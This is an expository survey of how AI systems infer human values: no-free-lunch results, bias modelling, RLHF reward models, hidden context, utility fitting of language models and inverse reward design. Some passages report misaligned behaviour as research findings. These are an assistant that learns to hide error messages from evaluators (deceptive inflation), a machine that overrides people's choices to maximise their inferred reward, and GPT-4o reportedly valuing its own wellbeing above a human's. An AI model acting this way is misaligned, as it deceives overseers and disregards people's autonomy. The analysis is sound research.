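There is also reason to doubt the conjecture. People explain each other in terms of wants and habits because such explanations are short and predict a lot. Perhaps the shortest program for Anna's policy computes what she wants and then how she will act on it. An observer could then extract her real pair from that program with a few extra bits, so the pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Proposition 8 would still apply, so the prior would give no principled reason to favour her reward over its opposite. If the conjecture is true, the problem is much worse, because a pair that is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one starts at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against, and observing Anna's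 behaviour will not improve those odds.

### Assumptions that people already make

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share normative assumptions. They hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raises a related difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers a plan to observe what users say and do, infer their preferences, and improve the world accordingly. He likes that researchers can start building such systems now. The "easy" problem in his title is what Shah calls ambitious value learning, with unlimited data and computing power. It is still hard because the system is supposed to find a better policy than the person's own.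 A machine that only copies Anna can leave the dishes without any theory of her mistakes, but one built to improve on her policy has to identify which of her actions were mistakes.

More hopeful researchers have replied with a thought experiment. If thousands of brilliant people spent generations studying a friendly alien species with its own values and biases, they would probably come to understand those values, much as physicists discover physical laws. The researchers conclude that it should be possible to automate this process. The thought experiment does suggest that the problem has a solution, but the investigators would bring their own normative assumptions, and automating their work would mean writing those assumptions down.

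### Learning the biases from data

Assuming noisy rationality is one way to specify the planner, but it leads to badly wrong inferences when someone repeats the same mistake. Suppose an observer assumes that Anna can only wash the dishes by hand or leave them, sets β to 5, and compares two hypotheses: that she prefers washing by 0.7, and that she prefers leaving them by 0.7. Each time she leaves the dishes for the evening, the odds that she prefers leaving them grow by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33. After five such evenings, they have grown by a factor of about 40 million.

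Evans and colleagues tried to avoid this by inferring specific biases together with the preferences. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian inference to detect short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who look only part of the way ahead, act, and then plan again, so their system can infer goals even from actions that fail (*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*). Both approaches consider a family of possible planners instead of assuming a single one, but the true planner has to be in that family or near it for the inference to work.

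*Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, submitted anonymously to a 2019 conference, allows a much larger family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising first try. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. It also trains the planner by supervised learning, which requires examples where the reward is already known.

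Known rewards can help an observer choose between a planner-reward pair and its opposite, which otherwise fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose the observer pays Anna for small tasks and finds that she always picks the best-paid one that takes less than five minutes. A planner that looks for the worst quick option would have picked the worst-paid of those short tasks. The observer has to assume that she wants the money and that she plans at home the way she plans when paid.

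Even an observer who knows the right planner cannot always infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. If Anna never considers chores that take longer than five minutes, then leaving a large pile of dishes shows nothing about how much she values washing them. The observer has to wait for an evening when there is only one plate, which takes less than five minutes to wash. If she washes it, the observer can infer that she prefers clean dishes to dirty ones.

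Successful inference would also create a new problem. A machine that has inferred that Anna values washing up at 0.7 and leaving the dishes at 0, but will always leave them, can gain 0.7 by making her wash up, whether by reminding her or by controlling her. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a person isn't fully rational, a machine that can override their choices scores higher on that person's reward function by turning them into a perfect maximiser of it. The formalism gives no value to letting people decide for themselves, unless the inferred reward happens to include it.

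### Looking inside the head

In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using information beyond behaviour. In their example, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob is betting as if he has that pair. She calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win so that she can flatter him, and trust his confidence. These two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call.

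Suppose, though, that Alice is one of two programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which reward she has, as long as the variable called "chance of winning" does represent her chance of winning. For a human brain, working out what each internal state represents is a hard problem, known as *symbol grounding*.

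Armstrong later built a research agenda on this idea. It starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons in someone's own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect. "I'd like to wake up to a clean kitchen" is one, and "I can't face the washing-up now" is another. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels it. The method collects more by asking short hypothetical questions. Questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, so these are chosen to avoid pushing the person into unusual states of mind. The method then extends similar preferences to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as Anna's wish to be less lazy, change the weights. If a clean kitchen has weight 3 and avoiding the work has weight 4, the sum favours leaving the dishes, but if her wish to be less lazy halves the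 second weight to 2, the sum favours washing up.

Theorem 1 does not apply to this method, because two people who behave identically can have different thoughts. Armstrong accepts that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption. The remaining difficulties are symbol grounding and extending preferences beyond familiar cases. One critic valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong classed this as a symbol grounding problem and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. The final utility function also depends on choices such as whether a wish to be less lazy halves a weight or removes it. Armstrong hopes these choices will not matter much, but this is hard to check without carrying out the synthesis.

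### Doing without a true utility function

Another reply is that people have no true utility function hidden behind their biases, so Theorem 1 is about finding something that doesn't exist. On this view, a description of what Anna wants is a rough model that helps others predict her, and a machine should look for the model of her that she would endorse. It could ask her whether she wishes she had washed up. Predicting her answer is an ordinary factual problem, and a machine can get better at it with data.

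This removes the need to split her policy into one true planner and one true reward, but it still needs an assumption. Anna's answer is also a piece of behaviour, and the indifferent planner explains it as easily as it explains the dishes. Her answer counts as evidence of what she wants only because someone has decided that it should. Defenders of this reply accept the point and compare it to induction, where everyone assumes, without being troubled by it, that the future will resemble the past. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports about their values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so the machine also needs a rule for which answers to count. Some critics go further and doubt that preferences are the right target at all.

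### Values inferred from other values

A machine that interpreted a person's behaviour correctly would still learn only a small part of what that person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things that people value. He proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference, from known values to unknown ones.

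His formula gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of a further outcome xᵢ. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she rates having flu at −100, believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and rates a sore arm at −1. Being vaccinated is then worth −1 + 0.06 × 100 = 5 to her. An observer who works backwards from the vaccination can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and so predict what she will think of other ways to avoid it. A standard utility function would include the value she places on being vaccinated but not her reason for valuing it.

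This helps with situations that nobody has faced, including catastrophes, where there is no behaviour to learn from. It doesn't help with Proposition 8, because if every r has the wrong sign, the formula gives every V the wrong sign too, and the error would be consistent across everything Miriam cares about. De Font-Reaulx relies on prior knowledge of people's beliefs and values to start the inference. He also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

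### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches someone learn what they like, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards, which only the learner sees.

They first assume only that the learner is *no-regret*, meaning that the average loss per step shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best action, but nothing more. Someone who always picks thrillers may love them and dislike everything else, or may be equally happy with anything, and the observer can't tell which, however long they watch. To find the best action, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last and 0 to the rest. This is very close to the greedy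 pair's reward, and it works here because the assumption guarantees that the learner's behaviour is eventually close to optimal.

An observer can recover more by assuming that the learner is noisily rational with a known β and acts on reward estimates that converge to the truth. The observer can then count how often the learner takes each action and convert the frequencies into rewards. If Anna washes up on 80 evenings out of 100 and β is 5, the estimated difference between washing and leaving is ln(4)/5, or about 0.28. The early evenings, when she was still finding out what she liked, distort this estimate less as the observer sees more evenings. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. This guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every action, and it is weak if some actions are very rare. In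 environments with several states, the method estimates how much better each action is than the others in the same state, which still leaves one unknown number per state, as Cao and colleagues found.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this model does not capture bounded rationality. It describes film-goers better than it describes procrastinators. If Anna really prefers clean dishes but still leaves them unwashed after ten years, she satisfies neither assumption.

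### Imperfect demonstrators with a declared limit

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow demonstrators to keep making mistakes indefinitely, but require an upper limit on how much each person loses by them. For each demonstrator, the observer finds every reward function under which that person's regret is at most a declared number ε, then keeps only the reward functions that pass this test for all demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the declared limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward function.

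None of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal, provided that together they cover enough of the environment. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy method it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method kept treating common mistakes as things the demonstrators wanted. In a second test, they trained a small language model on demonstrations from demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

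For the five pairs in the table, leaving the dishes loses Anna 0.7 under her real reward, nothing under the zero reward or the greedy pair's reward, and 1 under the anti-greedy and reversed rewards. A limit of 0.8 on her loss therefore excludes the last two. A second demonstrator can exclude the greedy pair's reward, which gives 1 for leaving the dishes. If Anna's flatmate always washes up by hand and has a limit of 0.1, that reward is ruled out because the flatmate would lose 1 every evening. This assumes that the two want the same things. No number of demonstrators can exclude the zero reward, so Kim and colleagues choose from the remaining rewards the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy, which they assume is worse.

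The observer cannot work out from Anna's behaviour that her limit should be 0.8. If the observer set it at 0.5, the method would discard her real reward and keep the zero reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results on validation data. Checking the results for Anna would require someone who already knows whether she wants the dishes washed.

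## Reward models fitted to people's comparisons

If an observer can't tell from a full sink whether Anna wants clean dishes, they can show her two results and ask which she prefers. Developers of language models do this on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score. The reward model is a utility function inferred from people's choices, and the developers train the language model to maximise it by writing answers that score highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the products that rely on RLHF or a variant of it.

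### From percentages to scores

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that someone prefers a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. Solving for the difference gives

r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 80% of people prefer a, the difference in scores is ln 4 = 1.39. An even split means equal scores, and a 99% preference means a difference of 4.6.

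The differences have to add up. If 80% prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, then a is 2.77 above c, and 94% should prefer a to c. If the real figure for that pair is also 80%, no set of scores fits all three. The fitting procedure then looks for the scores with the lowest average value of

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

where p is the observed share and P the predicted one. In this case it settles on scores that predict 73% for each of the two closer pairs and 87% for a over c.

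Suppose people choose by this formula and the observer knows β. Lang and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and others that ideal comparison data then determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to one constant. The rewards of individual steps can remain ambiguous, as they did for Anna's flat, but this does not change which policy is best. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant. These constants don't change the best policy either, as long as the language model can't influence which prompts it gets.

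The proof depends on people's choices being noisy. A reward model can infer how strong a preference is only from how often people choose the other way. If everyone prefers clean water to dirty water, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is infinite. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) therefore add a penalty for large scores to their analysis, so that a best fit always exists. When a preference is unanimous, the size of the fitted difference depends on the penalty and doesn't measure how much people care.

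The formula also assumes that the scores stay fixed while people make their choices. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that people's preferences can shift as they label examples, and that how the options are laid out on screen affects which one they pick.

### People who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a person's identity, their mood, or the instructions they were following. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

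Suppose that 60% of the students prefer an answer without the grant (A) by 1 unit, because reading about it wastes a little of their time. The other 40% prefer an answer that explains the grant (B) by 10 units, because they need the money. Nobody makes mistakes, so each student always picks the answer that is better for them. The reward model sees that 60% of choices favour A, and fits

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41

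The average utility of A minus that of B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so B is better by 3.4. The language model will still learn to write A. Its developers would get the same data from identical students who all mildly preferred A and chose noisily, and the formula treats disagreement between people as this kind of noise in one person's choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two answers, if every pair is equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks the answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. For example, suppose there is a third answer, C, which explains the grant badly. The richer students rank the answers A, B, C, and the poorer students B, C, A.

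| Answer | Average share, A and B only | With C added | With C added, and richer students claiming to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no grant) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (grant explained well) | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| C (grant explained badly) | – | 20% | 50% |

Adding a bad answer moves B from last place to first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. So the ranking depends partly on which answers the developers happened to include. In the last column, the richer students get A back to the top by lying about the other two answers. Social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

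The reward model ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same, reasonably ordinary kind of random noise to each answer's utility. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because income matters far more for one answer than for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other way of processing the comparisons would always recover average utility, because different average utilities can produce the same choices. If the majority had preferred A by 10 and the minority had preferred B by 1, A would be better by 5.6 on average, but every student would make the same choices as before.

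Asking people for numerical ratings would avoid this, because a least-squares fit to their utilities gives the average. But it isn't clear what the average means, because the scale of each person's utility function is arbitrary. Saying that one student's 10 is ten times another student's 1 requires a normative assumption about how to compare people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

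They tested their theory on a public dataset from Anthropic. People had picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction that applied to each comparison. The researchers measured how often each model scored the harmful answer higher on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and how often it scored the more helpful answer higher on ordinary prompts.

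| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, ranked by the bottom 1% of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the researchers' proposed remedy, which gives each answer a probability distribution of scores. A wide distribution is a sign that people judged the answer by different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of their distributions penalises answers that some people would reject, and this roughly halved the rate of the standard model trained on both halves. Using the distributions without this ranking method slightly raised the rate. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train chatbots with the models.

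### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

In the Pell Grant case, the students have information that the reward model lacks. Lang and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the evaluator lacks information. In their example, an AI assistant tries to install some software but fails, and it can either show the error message or redirect it where the user won't see it.

In their model, the evaluator sees an observation O(s) of what happened, s, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what the real events s′ might have been. The evaluator then chooses noisily according to the expected return under that belief, where the return G is the total reward of a course of events. A standard reward model assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns

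G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

This measures how good events look to the evaluator.

Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5. Hiding the error makes it −6, because the user will waste time finding out what went wrong. A log without errors could also mean that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0. If the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, they will value a log without errors at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. They will prefer it to the visible error 99% of the time, and the assistant will learn to hide its errors.

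Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than it is. They call it *overjustification* when a policy makes itself less useful in order to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with details the user would rather not read. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, any policy that RLHF prefers to the truly best one shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational given their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues describe as optimistic. They expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

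The problem would disappear if the user knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because the user would then know how often a failure is hidden when the log is clean. More realistically, the developers could work out what the user believes and correct for it. In the example, they would know that 0.9x + 0.1y = −0.6, where x is the value of doing nothing and y the value of a hidden failure. The true values of 0 and −6 satisfy this equation, but so do −1 and 3, which would make hidden failures desirable. In some environments, other comparisons provide the missing equation. Lang and colleagues prove that in others the remaining ambiguity is large enough to allow unlimited regret. The developers also need a way to learn the user's beliefs, and inferring them from the same choices would bring back the problem of the unknown planner.

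### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to language models' own choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs whose scores were close or that involved outcomes with few comparisons so far.

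They fitted a Thurstonian model, which differs slightly from Bradley-Terry. Each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, an 80% preference means a difference of 1.19.

The fitted utilities of larger models better predicted choices that the researchers had held back. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin flip. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at about the average utility of its possible results, as the expected-utility theorem requires. The researchers could partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

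Some of the inferred values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in a given country, and used these curves to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The exchange rates can make a weak preference look strong, because the logarithm turns a small difference in b into a large ratio when a is small. If a were 0.2 for both countries, a difference of 0.46 in b would give a rate of ten to one. Yet with variances of 1, a model with those utilities would save the favoured country's citizens only 63% of the time when the numbers were equal. That bias would still be worth correcting, but it is much weaker than a settled willingness to sacrifice ten people for one.

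Averaging over both orders stops a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference, but the habit then appears as indifference in the fitted utilities. A better test of whether these utilities are stable enough to count as values is whether they predict what a model does when the question changes. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. This is far above chance when there are many options, but the stated choice and the fitted utility still disagreed in more than a third of cases.

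The utilities were also easy to change. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it chose its highest-utility option in open-ended questions fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The utilities therefore describe how a model answers after particular training, and they give little reason to think it would keep those values under pressure to change.

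In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) suggest that it is unsurprising for models trained on the assumptions of utility theory to behave as the theory predicts. Mazeika and colleagues suspect a different cause. They attribute the resemblance between larger models' utilities to the similar text that the models learned from before any RLHF. Comparing utilities fitted to the same models before and after RLHF would help separate these explanations.

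### Are preferences the right target?

The problems so far concern inferring people's preferences correctly, but some critics think that even a perfect inference would miss what people value. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that the standard definition of preference treats a person as a black box that receives a situation and outputs a choice. He accepts that this definition has been very useful in economics, where a model often needs only the choices, but it leaves out people's reasons for choosing.

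One of Sotala's examples is a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the larger pile and get the smaller one, even though they understand the rule. A model based on their choices would represent them as wanting fewer treats. Sotala also cites evidence that wanting and liking involve different processes in the brain, so a person can crave what they don't enjoy. He describes how American law once gave landowners everything above their land, however high, which meant that aeroplanes trespassed on every property they flew over. Congress and the Supreme Court limited the right, presumably because owners lost little by it. They could not have reached that decision from a record of the old preference without the reasons for it.

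As a preliminary definition, Sotala proposes that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the feelings attached to those concepts encode how good the situations are.

His examples count strongly against reading values directly from choices, but less strongly against utility functions. A child can have a utility function that favours more treats and a planner that leads the child to point at the wrong tray. De Font-Reaulx's formula, which derives the value of one outcome from its effects on others, could represent why landowners cared about the air above them. Both replies depend on information about planners and reasons, which comparisons alone don't provide.

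Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a single number can represent what people value, because people may hold values that have no common measure. Suppose that Anna can't decide between spending Saturday with her sister and finishing a painting, and picks each half the time. A reward model fitted to her choices gives the two options equal scores. If she did value them equally, offering her ten pounds to paint should make her favour painting. But she may still be torn and pick each half the time, even though she would obviously rather paint with the ten pounds than without. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that allow for this, such as giving each option an interval of values and ranking two options only when their intervals don't overlap.

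They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values in a particular context, so a preference may not apply in another. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. For other tasks, they want an AI system to follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which everyone affected would negotiate. This doesn't require a utility function, but a developer still has to find out what people have agreed to and train a system to follow it. Training on comparisons is one of the main ways to do that.

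Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 to see how widely the field relies on preferences. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The sample somewhat overstates this reliance because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, most of which are about learning from human feedback. The readers who classified the papers agreed in about 85% of cases on the questions about preferences and utility, but in only 51% on whether a paper treated values as fixed.

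Defenders can reply, as some did to Theorem 1, that a utility function is only a summary that helps predict what someone will do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call the assumption behind such models "wildly successful" in the social sciences. Lambert notes that, in practice, researchers judge RLHF mostly by whether it improves a model's particular skills, and much less by whether it captures particular values.

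This is a good defence of using a utility function to predict choices, but a weaker one of maximising it. In the Pell Grant example, the fitted scores predict the students' choices perfectly, but they leave out how much the minority cares, so a chatbot that maximises them gives the worse answer on average.

### Learning several values separately

One response is to keep the summary but make it more detailed. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate reward function for each value, then learn how much weight each person gives each value. They concede that people may not reason this way, but hypothesise that the model represents the results of people's reasoning precisely enough. They leave testing this hypothesis on real-world cases to future work.

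In the paper's example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer one on the highway. Experts first compare routes on efficiency alone and on sustainability alone, which gives each route two scores. The driver in the table cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
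| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is worse on the value they care about more. A single reward model could record that choice but not the reason for it. With separate scores, an observer can also predict that the driver would switch to the city route if the congestion eased and that route's sustainability score rose to −1.5, bringing its total to −5.1. Sotala found this kind of generalisation missing.

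The method also solves part of the hidden context problem by giving each person their own weights. A second driver with weights of 4 and 1 would take the city route, and the observer would not have to merge the two drivers into one. But a single choice reveals little about the weights. The first driver's choice of the highway shows only that efficiency matters to them less than 2.67 times as much as sustainability. The weights also depend on the units. If the efficiency scores were ten times as large, weights of 2 and 1 would favour the city route, so "twice as important" has no meaning until someone fixes the scales. Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences requires the same choice of scales when it puts the preferences on a common one.

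Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that someone has already listed the relevant values, that everyone roughly agrees on what each one means, and that the people they observe choose rationally. But people often disagree about what a value such as fairness means, and the method would have to treat these disagreements as differences in how much weight people give the value. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

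Adding up weighted scores also means that enough of one value always makes up for a loss of another, as long as both have some weight, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection still applies. No finite weight on safety describes a driver who refuses to speed past a school however much time it would save.

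## A written reward function treated as evidence

Anna could also write a reward function for her robot instead of leaving it to infer one from her choices but, as the first section described, such functions go wrong when they leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about what its designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

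In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava. The function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that maximises it drives in. Alice's function is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for her true reward that worked in the environment she had in mind. The function would have been a sensible choice for that environment under many true rewards, including some that heavily penalise lava.

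### The likelihood and the posterior

The reward of a route ξ is w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as how many grass squares it crosses, and w gives each feature a weight. Alice's true weights are w\*, and she writes the proxy weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true reward:

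P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average of the features the robot would produce in M̃ by following w̃, and β measures how reliably Alice picks good proxies. This is noisy rationality again, with reward functions as the options. By Bayes' rule, the robot's posterior probability that the true weights are w is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ̃′) dw̃′

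P(w) is the prior. The normalising term Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy w̃′ that Alice could have written, where φ̃′ denotes the features that w̃′ would produce. Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a separate planning problem for each proxy and repeat the sum for every candidate w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z by summing over either a random sample of proxies or routes. The second method turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from the demonstrations.

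Suppose the robot can reach the target over five dirt squares or three grass squares. The true reward is −1 per dirt square and, with equal probability, either −3 or −1 per grass square. Alice can write a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot over the dirt, or one that ignores grass, which sends it over the grass. She writes the proxy that penalises grass, and β is 1.

| True extra cost of grass | Dirt route | Grass route | Z | Probability of Alice's proxy |
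|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per square | −5 | −9 | e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹ = 0.0069 | 98% |
| None | −5 | −3 | e⁻⁵ + e⁻³ = 0.0565 | 12% |

The probability that grass matters rises from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. The likelihood has the same numerator, e⁻⁵, in both rows, so the two likelihoods differ only because of the denominator Z, which depends on what Alice could have written instead.

### Lava and the cautious planner

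No route in the training environment crosses lava. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior on lava's weight equals the prior.

Suppose the prior gives a 20% chance that each lava square reduces the reward by 10 more than a dirt square does, and an 80% chance that lava is no worse than dirt. In a new environment, the robot can take a route of two squares, one of them lava, or a route of six dirt squares.

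| How the robot evaluates routes | Lava route | Dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's proxy, taken literally | −2 | −6 |
| Average over the posterior | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case in the posterior | −12 | −6 |

Being uncertain is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava, because maximising the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner. It draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the route that does best under the least favourable draw:

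ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_w w · φ(ξ)

This robot takes the dirt route if at least one draw makes lava dangerous. With ten draws, there is an 11% chance that none does. Taking the worst case separately for each square was more robust than taking it for the whole route, because it doesn't require a single draw to give every terrain a low reward.

The candidate rewards also need a common reference point before the robot can plan for the worst case. If one candidate scores every route 100 lower than the others do, it is always the worst case, and the robot ignores the rest. In the researchers' comparison, the best method gave the average features of the training environment a value of zero under every candidate.

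The cautious planner also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer will be more useful.

### The tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass.

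In the simplest test, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In a second test, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot that relied on the wrong one would head for the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design and cautious planning avoided lava in the first test, and in the second it went to targets on which both sensors agreed. A robot that took the proxy literally did much worse.

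A harder version had no lava indicator. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy came from 1,000 examples of known terrain, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The method still worked well when the proxy was a linear function of the 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target.

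The researchers generated all these proxies themselves, some of them at random. The tests are therefore evidence that the inference and the planner work, but not that real designers make the kind of mistakes the likelihood assumes.

### When the assumption about the designer is false

Suppose the training map did contain the lava shortcut, but Alice never noticed it. The robot assumes that she chose between penalising lava and ignoring it, and that she knew what each would lead to. Under these assumptions, the probability that she would ignore lava is 0.25% if it is dangerous and 98% if it is harmless. Because she ignored it, the robot's probability that lava is dangerous falls from 20% to 0.06%, and even a cautious planner will probably drive into it. The same happens if Alice noticed the lava but had no way to write a penalty for it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly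 that the method takes as known both the proxy and the set of options it came from.

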